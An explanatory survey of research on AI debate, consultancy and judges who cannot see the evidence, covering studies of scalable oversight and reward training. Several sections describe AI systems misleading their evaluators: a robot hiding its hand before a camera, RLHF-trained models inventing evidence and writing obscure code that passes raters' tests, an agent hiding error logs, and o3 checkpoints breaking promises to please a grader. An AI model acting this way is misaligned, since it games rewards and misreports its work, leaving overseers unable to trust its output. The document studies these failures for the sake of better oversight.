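When a judge can't read the evidence, or makes poor use of it, systems that have read it can argue before the judge. In a *debate*, two of these systems argue for different answers and the judge picks one. In *consultancy*, a single system argues for one answer. Researchers compare the two to find out what an opponent adds.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treated this as something to test in each setting, and most later work has tested it by hiding a text from the judge.

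### Why an opponent helps

In the earlier example of the trainee's hotel in Oslo, section 4.2 of the travel policy set the limit at $240 and an appendix lowered it for trainees, say to $180. Suppose the judge can't read the policy, but software checks whether quotations from it are genuine. A consultant arguing for $240 can quote section 4.2 and leave out the appendix. In a debate, the opponent will quote the appendix, and the debater arguing for $240 will have no genuine quotation to answer it with.

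The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses a similar situation, in which people try to influence a decision by supplying information that the decision-maker can verify. They can withhold facts but can't forge them. A well-informed and sceptical decision-maker may not even need these people to compete with each other. If the judge knows that the policy has an appendix on trainees and that the consultant wants the answer to be $240, it can treat the consultant's failure to quote the appendix as a sign that the appendix doesn't support that answer.

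Most judges don't know what they aren't being shown. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties can reduce or even remove the judge's need to know this if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Having two parties is not enough. If one debater argued for $240 and the other for $260, neither would gain from quoting the appendix, and the judge would have to choose between two wrong answers.

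The argument also fails if the debaters can invent evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin stays hidden. One debater says heads and the other says tails however it landed, so the judge hears the same debate either way. The same limit on blind judges applies here, because the judge sees only the transcript. Debate can help only if the evidence affects what the debaters say or show.

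### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw a digit that the judge did not. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which had to be part of the pen stroke, until the judge had four or six. The judge, a small image classifier trained on random selections of such pixels, decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

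| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar must keep to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column uses a strict test. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted a success only if the true digit beat all nine. In the third column, the liar never had to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. With four pixels, making the liar commit to one digit raised accuracy by 25.5 points, more than twice what debate had added without that rule. A team that runs debates should therefore have both debaters state their answers before they argue.

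The players in this game were close to ideal. They chose each pixel by simulating thousands of continuations with full access to the judge. They also could not mislead it with words, so arguments in ordinary language had to be tested separately.

### A hidden story and two answers

Most of those tests use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used its science-fiction stories, because a judge can't know the plot of an invented story from general knowledge. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had answered wrongly. Each debate went as follows:

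1. Two debaters read the story, which averaged 27,700 characters. One had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.
2. The judge saw the question and both answers, but not the story, and gave a starting probability for each answer.
3. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, so neither could respond to the other yet.
4. In later rounds, the judge could comment or ask questions before the debaters replied in turn. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted the words that matched the story exactly.
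5. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and chose whether to continue.

The consultancies worked the same way, except that a single expert had twice the space. The expert had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge did not know which answer was correct.

To discourage judges from waiting until the debaters had revealed the whole story, Michael and colleagues scored them by

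*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended 90% sure would score −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping there would score −1.

### From no benefit to 88% accuracy

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help other people choose the correct answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but the judges still did about as well without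 the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later. Their human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancies. The debaters, many of them from a university debate team, revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Their evidence has some weaknesses. The difference between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy several months after the debates began, when some of the participants were different. The judges were overconfident. Their average score in debates was −0.89, hardly better than the −1 a judge would get for stopping at 50%. A judge who was always 84% sure and right 84% of the time would have averaged about −0.63 before the deduction for length.

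*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. The table compares the two studies.

| Judge and speakers | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
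|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| LLM judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The last column shows how much a judge still loses by not reading the story. The LLM judge with debate recovered about 60% of the gap between answering alone and reading the story. The human judges may have recovered nearly all of it, but their 89% benchmark is uncertain. It comes from earlier readers who answered a slightly harder set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better on the questions in their own study. If readers had answered all of those correctly, the human judges would have recovered 70% of the gap. The 92.5% for the 2023 study is also an estimate, based on how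 often the debaters thought the official answer was wrong or arguable.

GPT-4 debaters did not help judges more than consultants did in the 2023 study, probably because they argued badly. They quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and about a third of what they quoted was repetition. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the correct answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

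Consultancy may therefore look safe only while the consultants are unconvincing. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, the judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This gives some support to the claim that lies are harder to defend when an opponent can challenge them, although Kenton and colleagues later found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters.

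*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) attributes to Michael and colleagues an explanation of why the earliest debates did not help. Michael and colleagues' debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and those judges had no access to the story, whereas the earlier judges had seen it briefly. Later results cast doubt on the importance of the first two differences. Khan and colleagues' human judges did no better when they could question the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. The hidden story is therefore the most likely explanation. But the debaters in those later studies were models, and extra rounds may matter more when the debaters are people. In the human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round.

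### Why debate does less for a judge that lacks skill

Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks to compare judges that lack evidence with judges that lack skill. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges, including itself. On the three tasks where the judge could not see the article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone. But all four did best when they read the article themselves.

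On the text tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, the effect of debate depended on the judge model. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Debate made no significant difference on questions about images that the judge and the debaters could all see.

The likely reason is that a hidden article leaves the judge with little to go on, so one quotation can supply the deciding fact. When the judge already has all the facts, the debaters can offer only reasoning, and telling good reasoning from bad takes some of the skill the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. They also suspect that current models have been trained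 much more to answer questions than to judge debates.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge with full access. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to accept its claims without checking them. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a team can check for both conditions before running debates.

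*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, also tests a gap in knowledge and ability, with no hidden document. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, before people who weren't experts in them. The share of judges choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after), though those judges started closer to the truth and had less to correct. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not statistically significant.

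The results with weaker models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models could often answer correctly before the debate, so it had little room to improve their accuracy and could lead them to abandon a correct answer. An LLM judge whose only access to a private document is through the debate is closer to the situation in Khan and colleagues' study, where debate raised accuracy by 28 points.

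### Consultancy as a comparison

Debate's advantage over consultancy comes partly from how researchers set up consultancy. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it much less reliable than most systems a team would grade. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks, that answer was correct 88% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would have been right just as often. Judges were more accurate overall with this kind of consultancy than with a debate in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it.

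But the judges believed these consultants about as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and a few more of the right ones. A team grading to find the system's errors therefore has good reason to include an opponent, though a team that only wants the most accurate set of answers may do better without one.

### Arguing about a picture the judge cannot see

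A text-only judge that can check a quotation still can't check a debater's statement that a sign in a photograph is red. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate with such a judge. Four small open models answered questions about images from three benchmarks. Whenever two of them disagreed, they debated for two rounds, each defending its own answer. The judge, a larger text-only model, read the debate and each debater's description of the image.

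The table covers only questions on which the models disagreed. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of the model's own answers, and the others show the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

| Model | Own answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

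Debate helped the weakest model most, as expected, since its opponents were usually better. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, debate was 5.5 points more accurate than the model on its own but only 0.6 points more accurate than consultancy. Accuracy fell in some pairings where one model was much stronger than the other. An accuracy of about 60% is also too low to rely on a single verdict.

The judge had some basis for a decision, despite what the coin example might suggest. Either model could describe any image it liked, but both were defending answers they had actually given, and they weren't skilled liars. A model that had misread a picture might contradict its own description of it, and the judge was instructed to look for such contradictions.

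This method would fail against a debater with a false but consistent account. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description. They may have made this more likely by telling the judge to give more credibility to more detailed arguments. A model that invents details could benefit from this, as it could with the judges that preferred fuller answers.

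If the debaters could reveal small parts of the image, the judge would have something to verify. Irving and colleagues tried this with people debating whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If one said that a spot was the cat's green eye, the other might reply that it was a blade of grass. The first could then point out that there was no green just above or below it. They continued until they disagreed about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater could reveal. A debater who disputed a pixel's colour but declined to reveal it in effect conceded the point. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they did not run a formal experiment.

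If the judge can read images, a team could let each debater submit a few small crops that software cuts from the original. A text-only judge would need some other trusted source, such as a program that reads the words on a sign.

### What agreement between the debaters hides

Adhikari and Lapata's debaters argued only when they disagreed, so the judge never saw an error that both had made. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about photographs. They give the same answer to 70, and 10 of those shared answers are wrong. They debate the other 30, and the judge picks the correct answer in 18. That gives 78 correct answers, 60 shared and 18 debated. Even a perfect judge could not get more than 90, because the 10 shared errors are never debated. A team that reports only the accuracy of the debates leaves those errors out of its figures.

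Two models trained on similar data may well misread the same photograph in the same way, and two copies of one model are even more likely to. A team should therefore check a sample of the agreed answers against the photographs.

It could also require one debater to oppose every answer, as in the hidden-story tests. This guarantees an argument, but the argument may be weak, because an opponent that has also misread the photograph can't identify the error in the answer it attacks. In those tests, one of the two answers was always correct. In ordinary grading both may be wrong, so the judge should be able to reject both, as Adhikari and Lapata's judge could on multiple-choice questions.

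### How much the quotations do

In the hidden-story experiments, the quotations may have mattered more than the arguments. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. An LLM judge did best with quotations only and worst with arguments only. The arguments made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to explain away the evidence.

Kenton and colleagues see the reliance on verified quotations as a limitation, because people supervising much more capable systems may have no such tool for checking evidence. Judges who did well with verified quotations have not shown that they could follow an expert's argument without them. But a team that grades answers drawn from documents can easily verify quotations, so this limitation matters less for that team.

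An opponent still helps the judge in a way that quotations alone don't. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did, yet judges were less accurate after consultancies than after debates. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, so it evidently matters who chooses the quotations. A team could start with the simplest version, in which two opposed systems each submit a few quotations and no argument, then add arguments and keep them only if the judge's accuracy improves.

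### Partial checks can favour one side

Verification can help a liar if it works for some kinds of evidence and not for others. In the pixel game, the debaters could reveal ink but not blank paper, so successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 because the honest debater could not reveal the blank space where an 8 would have ink.

Quotations have the same weakness, because they can't prove that something is missing from a document. Suppose one debater says an inquiry never criticised a maintenance firm, and the other says it did. A judge that expects a quotation for every claim will penalise the first debater even when that debater is right. A fairer rule would require the second debater to quote the criticism and treat a failure to do so as evidence against that debater's claim. The failure still wouldn't be proof, because the second debater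 may have overlooked the relevant page.

Judges can also be careless about verification. Khan and colleagues found that LLM judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Removing unverified quotations before the judge reads the transcript would be safer. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken, so a weak critic could leave the judge worse informed than it would have been alone.

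### Flaws buried in long arguments

Debate is supposed to let a judge settle a large question by checking one small part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose one debater claims to know the number of primes below a million, and gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

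Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions it can check directly.

The method works only if the honest debater can tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described debates in which the honest debater cannot, which they called the *obfuscated arguments* problem. The dishonest debater builds a long and complicated chain of reasoning, and the honest one has no short, simple rebuttal. Suppose a system argues from 200 adjustments to a company's accounts that it was solvent. The system's opponent may have good independent reasons to think the company was bankrupt, but be unable to say which adjustment is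 wrong. A judge that expects the opponent to name the faulty adjustment would side with the wrong debater.

This is a minor problem for a short story, because an honest debater can usually find the sentence that contradicts a false claim. It is more serious when a conclusion depends on hundreds of pages and many small inferences. A strict word limit doesn't solve it, because some correct arguments are long too.

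A later proposal, *prover-estimator debate* (2025), is meant to reduce the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. One side tries to prove a claim, and the other estimates how likely each part of the claim is to be true. The case for it is so far theoretical, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

A judge should be able to report that a debate has not settled the question. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Their LLM judges were overconfident, so a team using an LLM judge should set the confidence threshold using debates whose correct answers it already knows.

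## Revising answers and training models on the judge's verdicts

A judge's mistakes matter more once a system acts on them. Suppose a blind judge complains about the travel assistant's correct answer of $240. If the team only counts complaints, it gets a misleading count. If the assistant rewrites its answer to satisfy the judge, the traveller gets a worse answer. If a developer trains the assistant on thousands of such verdicts, its later answers get worse too.

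### Revision on a judge's report

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of revision on IFEval, a public set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses that had to satisfy 1,664 instructions in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each response, and the model that wrote it revised it once, only if the judge reported a fault. The program then checked the instructions again. A program suits this step better than a second judge, which might share the first judge's errors and count harmful revisions as improvements.

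They ran the same experiment on the short questions from HaluEval QA and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, with Llama-3.1-8B revising the answers.

| What the model received | Instructions satisfied | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| A blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
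| An informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| The checking program's own findings | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the blind judge's reports led the models to fix 90 failed instructions and break 331 that they had satisfied. Models that were simply told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56, about a sixth as many. They had good information even without a report, because they could reread the user's prompt.

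The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken instructions. The models broke the other 146, which the judge had not mentioned, while editing something else. Revising an answer in response to a judge's report can therefore damage sound parts that the report never mentions.

The damage was so large partly because most of the work was already right. Before revision, the responses satisfied about 1,400 instructions and failed about 270. Acting on the blind judge's reports fixed a third of the failures but made nearly a quarter of the satisfied instructions fail. At that rate of repair, revision avoids a net loss only if it breaks no more than about 6% of the satisfied instructions. Better systems have more to lose from false alarms because they have fewer failures to fix and more correct work to damage. For a system that already satisfies 95% of its instructions, the limit at the same repair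 rate is below 2%.

Repeated revision made the responses worse when the judge could not see what the model saw. On a subset of 300 responses, with a new report each round, the share of satisfied instructions fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. With an informed judge, the share rose each round and ended at about 93%, compared with 89.9% for models that received no reports.

The informed judge's advantage over plain revision is uncertain. It was only 1.3 points on the full set, and plain revision did slightly better in the first round on the subset. The informed judge's reports were also often wrong. In one test on the subset, it wrongly flagged 52% of the instructions that the responses had satisfied.

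Kumar and colleagues tried several ways to limit the harm. When the models acted only on the blind judge's most serious complaint, the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the judge more of the instructions worked much better. With 63% of them in view, a loss of 12.0 points became a gain of 4.2, close to the 4.8 gained with all of them. Replacing the informed judge's written report with a score from 1 to 5, which gives the model a reason to change something without indicating what, produced a gain of 3.6 points, less than the 5.9 from plain revision on the same responses.

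### A judge that sees the request but not the rules

The blind judge in the instruction test saw only the response. Most judges in use also see the user's request but may not see the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. For example, a system prompt might limit replies to 50 words. A judge that can't see this limit could call a reply too brief, and the model would then break the limit in response.

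Kumar and colleagues had a model rewrite each request without its requirements on format, length, capital letters, keywords and structure. The judge saw the rewritten request and the response. One round of revision broke 66 instructions and fixed 28, lowering the share satisfied by 8.0 percentage points. That was 13.9 points worse than plain revision. Two more runs gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points, so the result is stable. However, it comes from one dataset, and they added this test after their planned ones.

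The results on questions and arithmetic are weaker. On questions, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Revising based on its reports lowered the score by 3.7 points, but plain revision lowered it by 3.0, so the reports may have added nothing to the harm. On arithmetic, the blind judge's loss could be due to chance, and plain revision was by far the worst option, breaking 69 of 265 correct solutions. Even revising based on the informed judge's reports broke 29 solutions and fixed only 23.

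Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its response by rereading the instruction, but has no new information to check a finished calculation against. If it is told to revise anyway, it may change a correct answer. They did not test this explanation.

They also repeated the experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Its blind reports lowered scores by 9.2 points on instructions, 7.3 on questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. Its informed reports raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, much better than Gemini's on the last two tasks. The direction of every result held in two further runs. The harm from blind reports therefore seems more predictable than the benefit from informed ones, which depends on the judge.

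Before letting a system revise its own work, a team should test whether revising from the judge's reports produces better answers than a plain instruction to revise or no revision. It should also keep each original answer unless a check that played no part in the revision confirms that the new one is better.

### A robot hand and a camera

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the system to get higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour to give.

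The same post describes a failure in which evaluators used video clips to judge whether another simulated robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle. The evaluators couldn't tell the difference, and their approval trained the robot to keep doing this. Training reinforces whatever earns approval, so the robot didn't need any notion of deceiving anyone.

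OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene. The lines helped the evaluators judge depth, so they could see the difference between a real grasp and a false one.

### What training maximises when evaluators see only part

Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of a system's behaviour. Let *s* be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, *O*(*s*) what the evaluator sees of it, and *G*(*s*) how good it really is by the evaluator's own standards. Many different sequences of events can look the same, so the evaluator has a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*), which is the probability that *s*′ happened given the view *o*. The apparent value of *s* is the average value of everything the evaluator thinks might have happened:

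*Ĝ*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′), summed over all *s*′.

When evaluators compare two attempts, they prefer the first with probability

σ(β[*Ĝ*(*s*₁) − *Ĝ*(*s*₂)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability and β measures how consistently they choose the attempt that looks better. Ordinary training treats these choices as if the evaluators had seen everything. With enough comparisons it learns *Ĝ*, apart from a constant that makes no difference, although the developer wanted *G*.

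A *policy*, written π, is the system's way of choosing what to do. Let *J*(π) be the average of *G* over the attempts that π produces, and *Ĵ*(π) the average of *Ĝ*. The developer wants the policy with the highest *J*, but training optimizes for *Ĵ*.

The difference comes from two kinds of error. The evaluator overestimates an attempt by *E*⁺ = max(0, *Ĝ* − *G*) or underestimates it by *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *Ĝ*). Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

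*Ĵ*(π) = *J*(π) + *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π).

A policy can therefore raise its score by doing better work, by making the evaluator overestimate it more, or by making the evaluator underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better than the reference and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy really is worse than the reference, but the evaluator underestimates it less. It pays a real cost to make a good impression.

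They prove that training on partial views leads to at least one of these whenever it picks the wrong policy. More precisely, if a policy π* has the highest *J* but not the highest *Ĵ*, and a policy π̂ has the highest *Ĵ* but not the highest *J*, then π̂ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The equation above shows why. π̂ looks better than π* but is worse, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger for π̂ than for π*. Either *E*⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation because π̂ also looks better, or *E*⁻ is lower, which is overjustification because π̂ is also worse.

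The theorem assumes that events completely determine what the evaluator sees, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that evaluators choose according to the formula. It also assumes that their beliefs stay the same as the system changes. If an evaluator were perfectly rational and knew exactly how the system behaved, their errors would cancel out on average, so *Ĵ* would equal *J*. Real evaluators know much less and are less consistent than the formula assumes, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

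### A worked example

The earlier example of an agent that hides error messages shows both failures. The agent has installed graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also set the installation to hide any error message, but the user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure loses 1 point more. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time.

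The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2.

| What the agent does next | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3.0 | ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5 |
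| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

In training, the agent therefore learns to hide errors, although hiding them is half a point worse than logging them. The evaluator overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average, so this behavior is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator would help here. If it assigned a 90% probability to a log with no errors hiding a failure, it would value that log at 0.9(−5) + 0.1(1) = −4.4. That is less than the −4 for a visible failure, so logging errors would score higher. This holds whenever the assigned probability is above five-sixths.

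But the same suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the judge values the resulting quiet log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error is worth 0.1(11) + 0.9(−4) = −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the judge rates the attempt higher than stopping. Lang and colleagues found both behaviours in simulated training with these numbers.

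So a team can't solve the problem just by telling evaluators to be more suspicious or more trusting. The right amount of suspicion depends on how the system behaves, which the evaluator can't see.

### When a model of the evaluator's belief helps

If a developer knew what evaluators believed, training could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback would then determine the true values except for an *ambiguity*, the set of changes to those values that would leave the evaluator's average the same for every possible view. Formally, this set is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the matrix of beliefs and **Γ** converts rewards for single states into values for whole sequences. The feedback determines the values, up to a constant, only if this set contains nothing but zero.

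In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains even if the developer models the evaluator correctly, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, a reward of 10 for success in either case leads to the same feedback as a reward of 0 for success with errors visible and 20 for success with errors hidden. A system that learned the second pair of rewards would have a strong reason to hide errors.

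In Lang and colleagues' second example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, so if no message appears, the installation may have succeeded or the agent may never have tried it. Ordinary training goes wrong in two ways. If evaluators are trusting, the agent skips NumPy and lets them assume it is installed. If they are suspicious, the agent proves that the installation worked by printing long logs they don't want. But the other possible logs give enough information about the separate rewards, so training that models the evaluator's belief can recover the true values without ambiguity.

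In simulations of four settings, two from each example, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that modelled the evaluator's belief found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the evaluator's belief causes only a small error in the values. With ambiguity, some values that fit the feedback perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training.

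The main obstacle is that nobody can list an evaluator's probabilities for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a simpler description, which assumes that people think about a few features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. A person's feedback is the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. If an evaluator praises a clip because the hand seems to hold the ball, training should credit the praise to holding the ball, so a hand that only hovers in front of the ball would get no reward.

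This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If an evaluator always assumes that a ball in the robot's hand is undamaged, the feedback gives only the combined value of the two features and can't be used to work out how bad it is to crush the ball.

Lang and Forré also show that a developer can use a different set of features from the evaluator's, provided that a linear formula converts it into the evaluator's features in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs, and that the set is complete enough to separate the values. They suggest that the internal features of large AI models might work. They did not test this proposal with experiments, and it still requires the developer to know what really happened in each attempt. If the developer has a record of that, showing it to the evaluator would often be simpler.

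### Raters with the evidence but little time

People can also be misled when they have the evidence but not enough time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. In the reading task, raters had three minutes to review the question, the passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to review the problem and the model's program, and could write and run their own tests.

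The raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, but their verdicts were not used for training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model that imitated human judgments of answers and arguments, and another with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest. This was meant to imitate the raters, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

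| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first reading test, raters misjudged 58.5% of outputs after training, which is worse than random guessing. The raters weren't careless, since they used their full three minutes in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

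After training, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The wrong programs had more complicated structures, which made them harder to read, and they often passed all the tests that the raters wrote. The programming result is close to a case of missing evidence, because the reward depended on only two of the tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. The main cause therefore seems to be the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

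Both models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But the study shows the risk of judging a trained model by the same kind of hurried ratings that the reward imitates. A team that did so would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and probably concluded that the model had improved.

### Training that favours the grader's wishes

A system can also learn to act on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developer wants.

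They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Including both parties mattered because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

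Both copies then took a coding test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete the task only by breaking that promise. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of the training run | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
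|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern.

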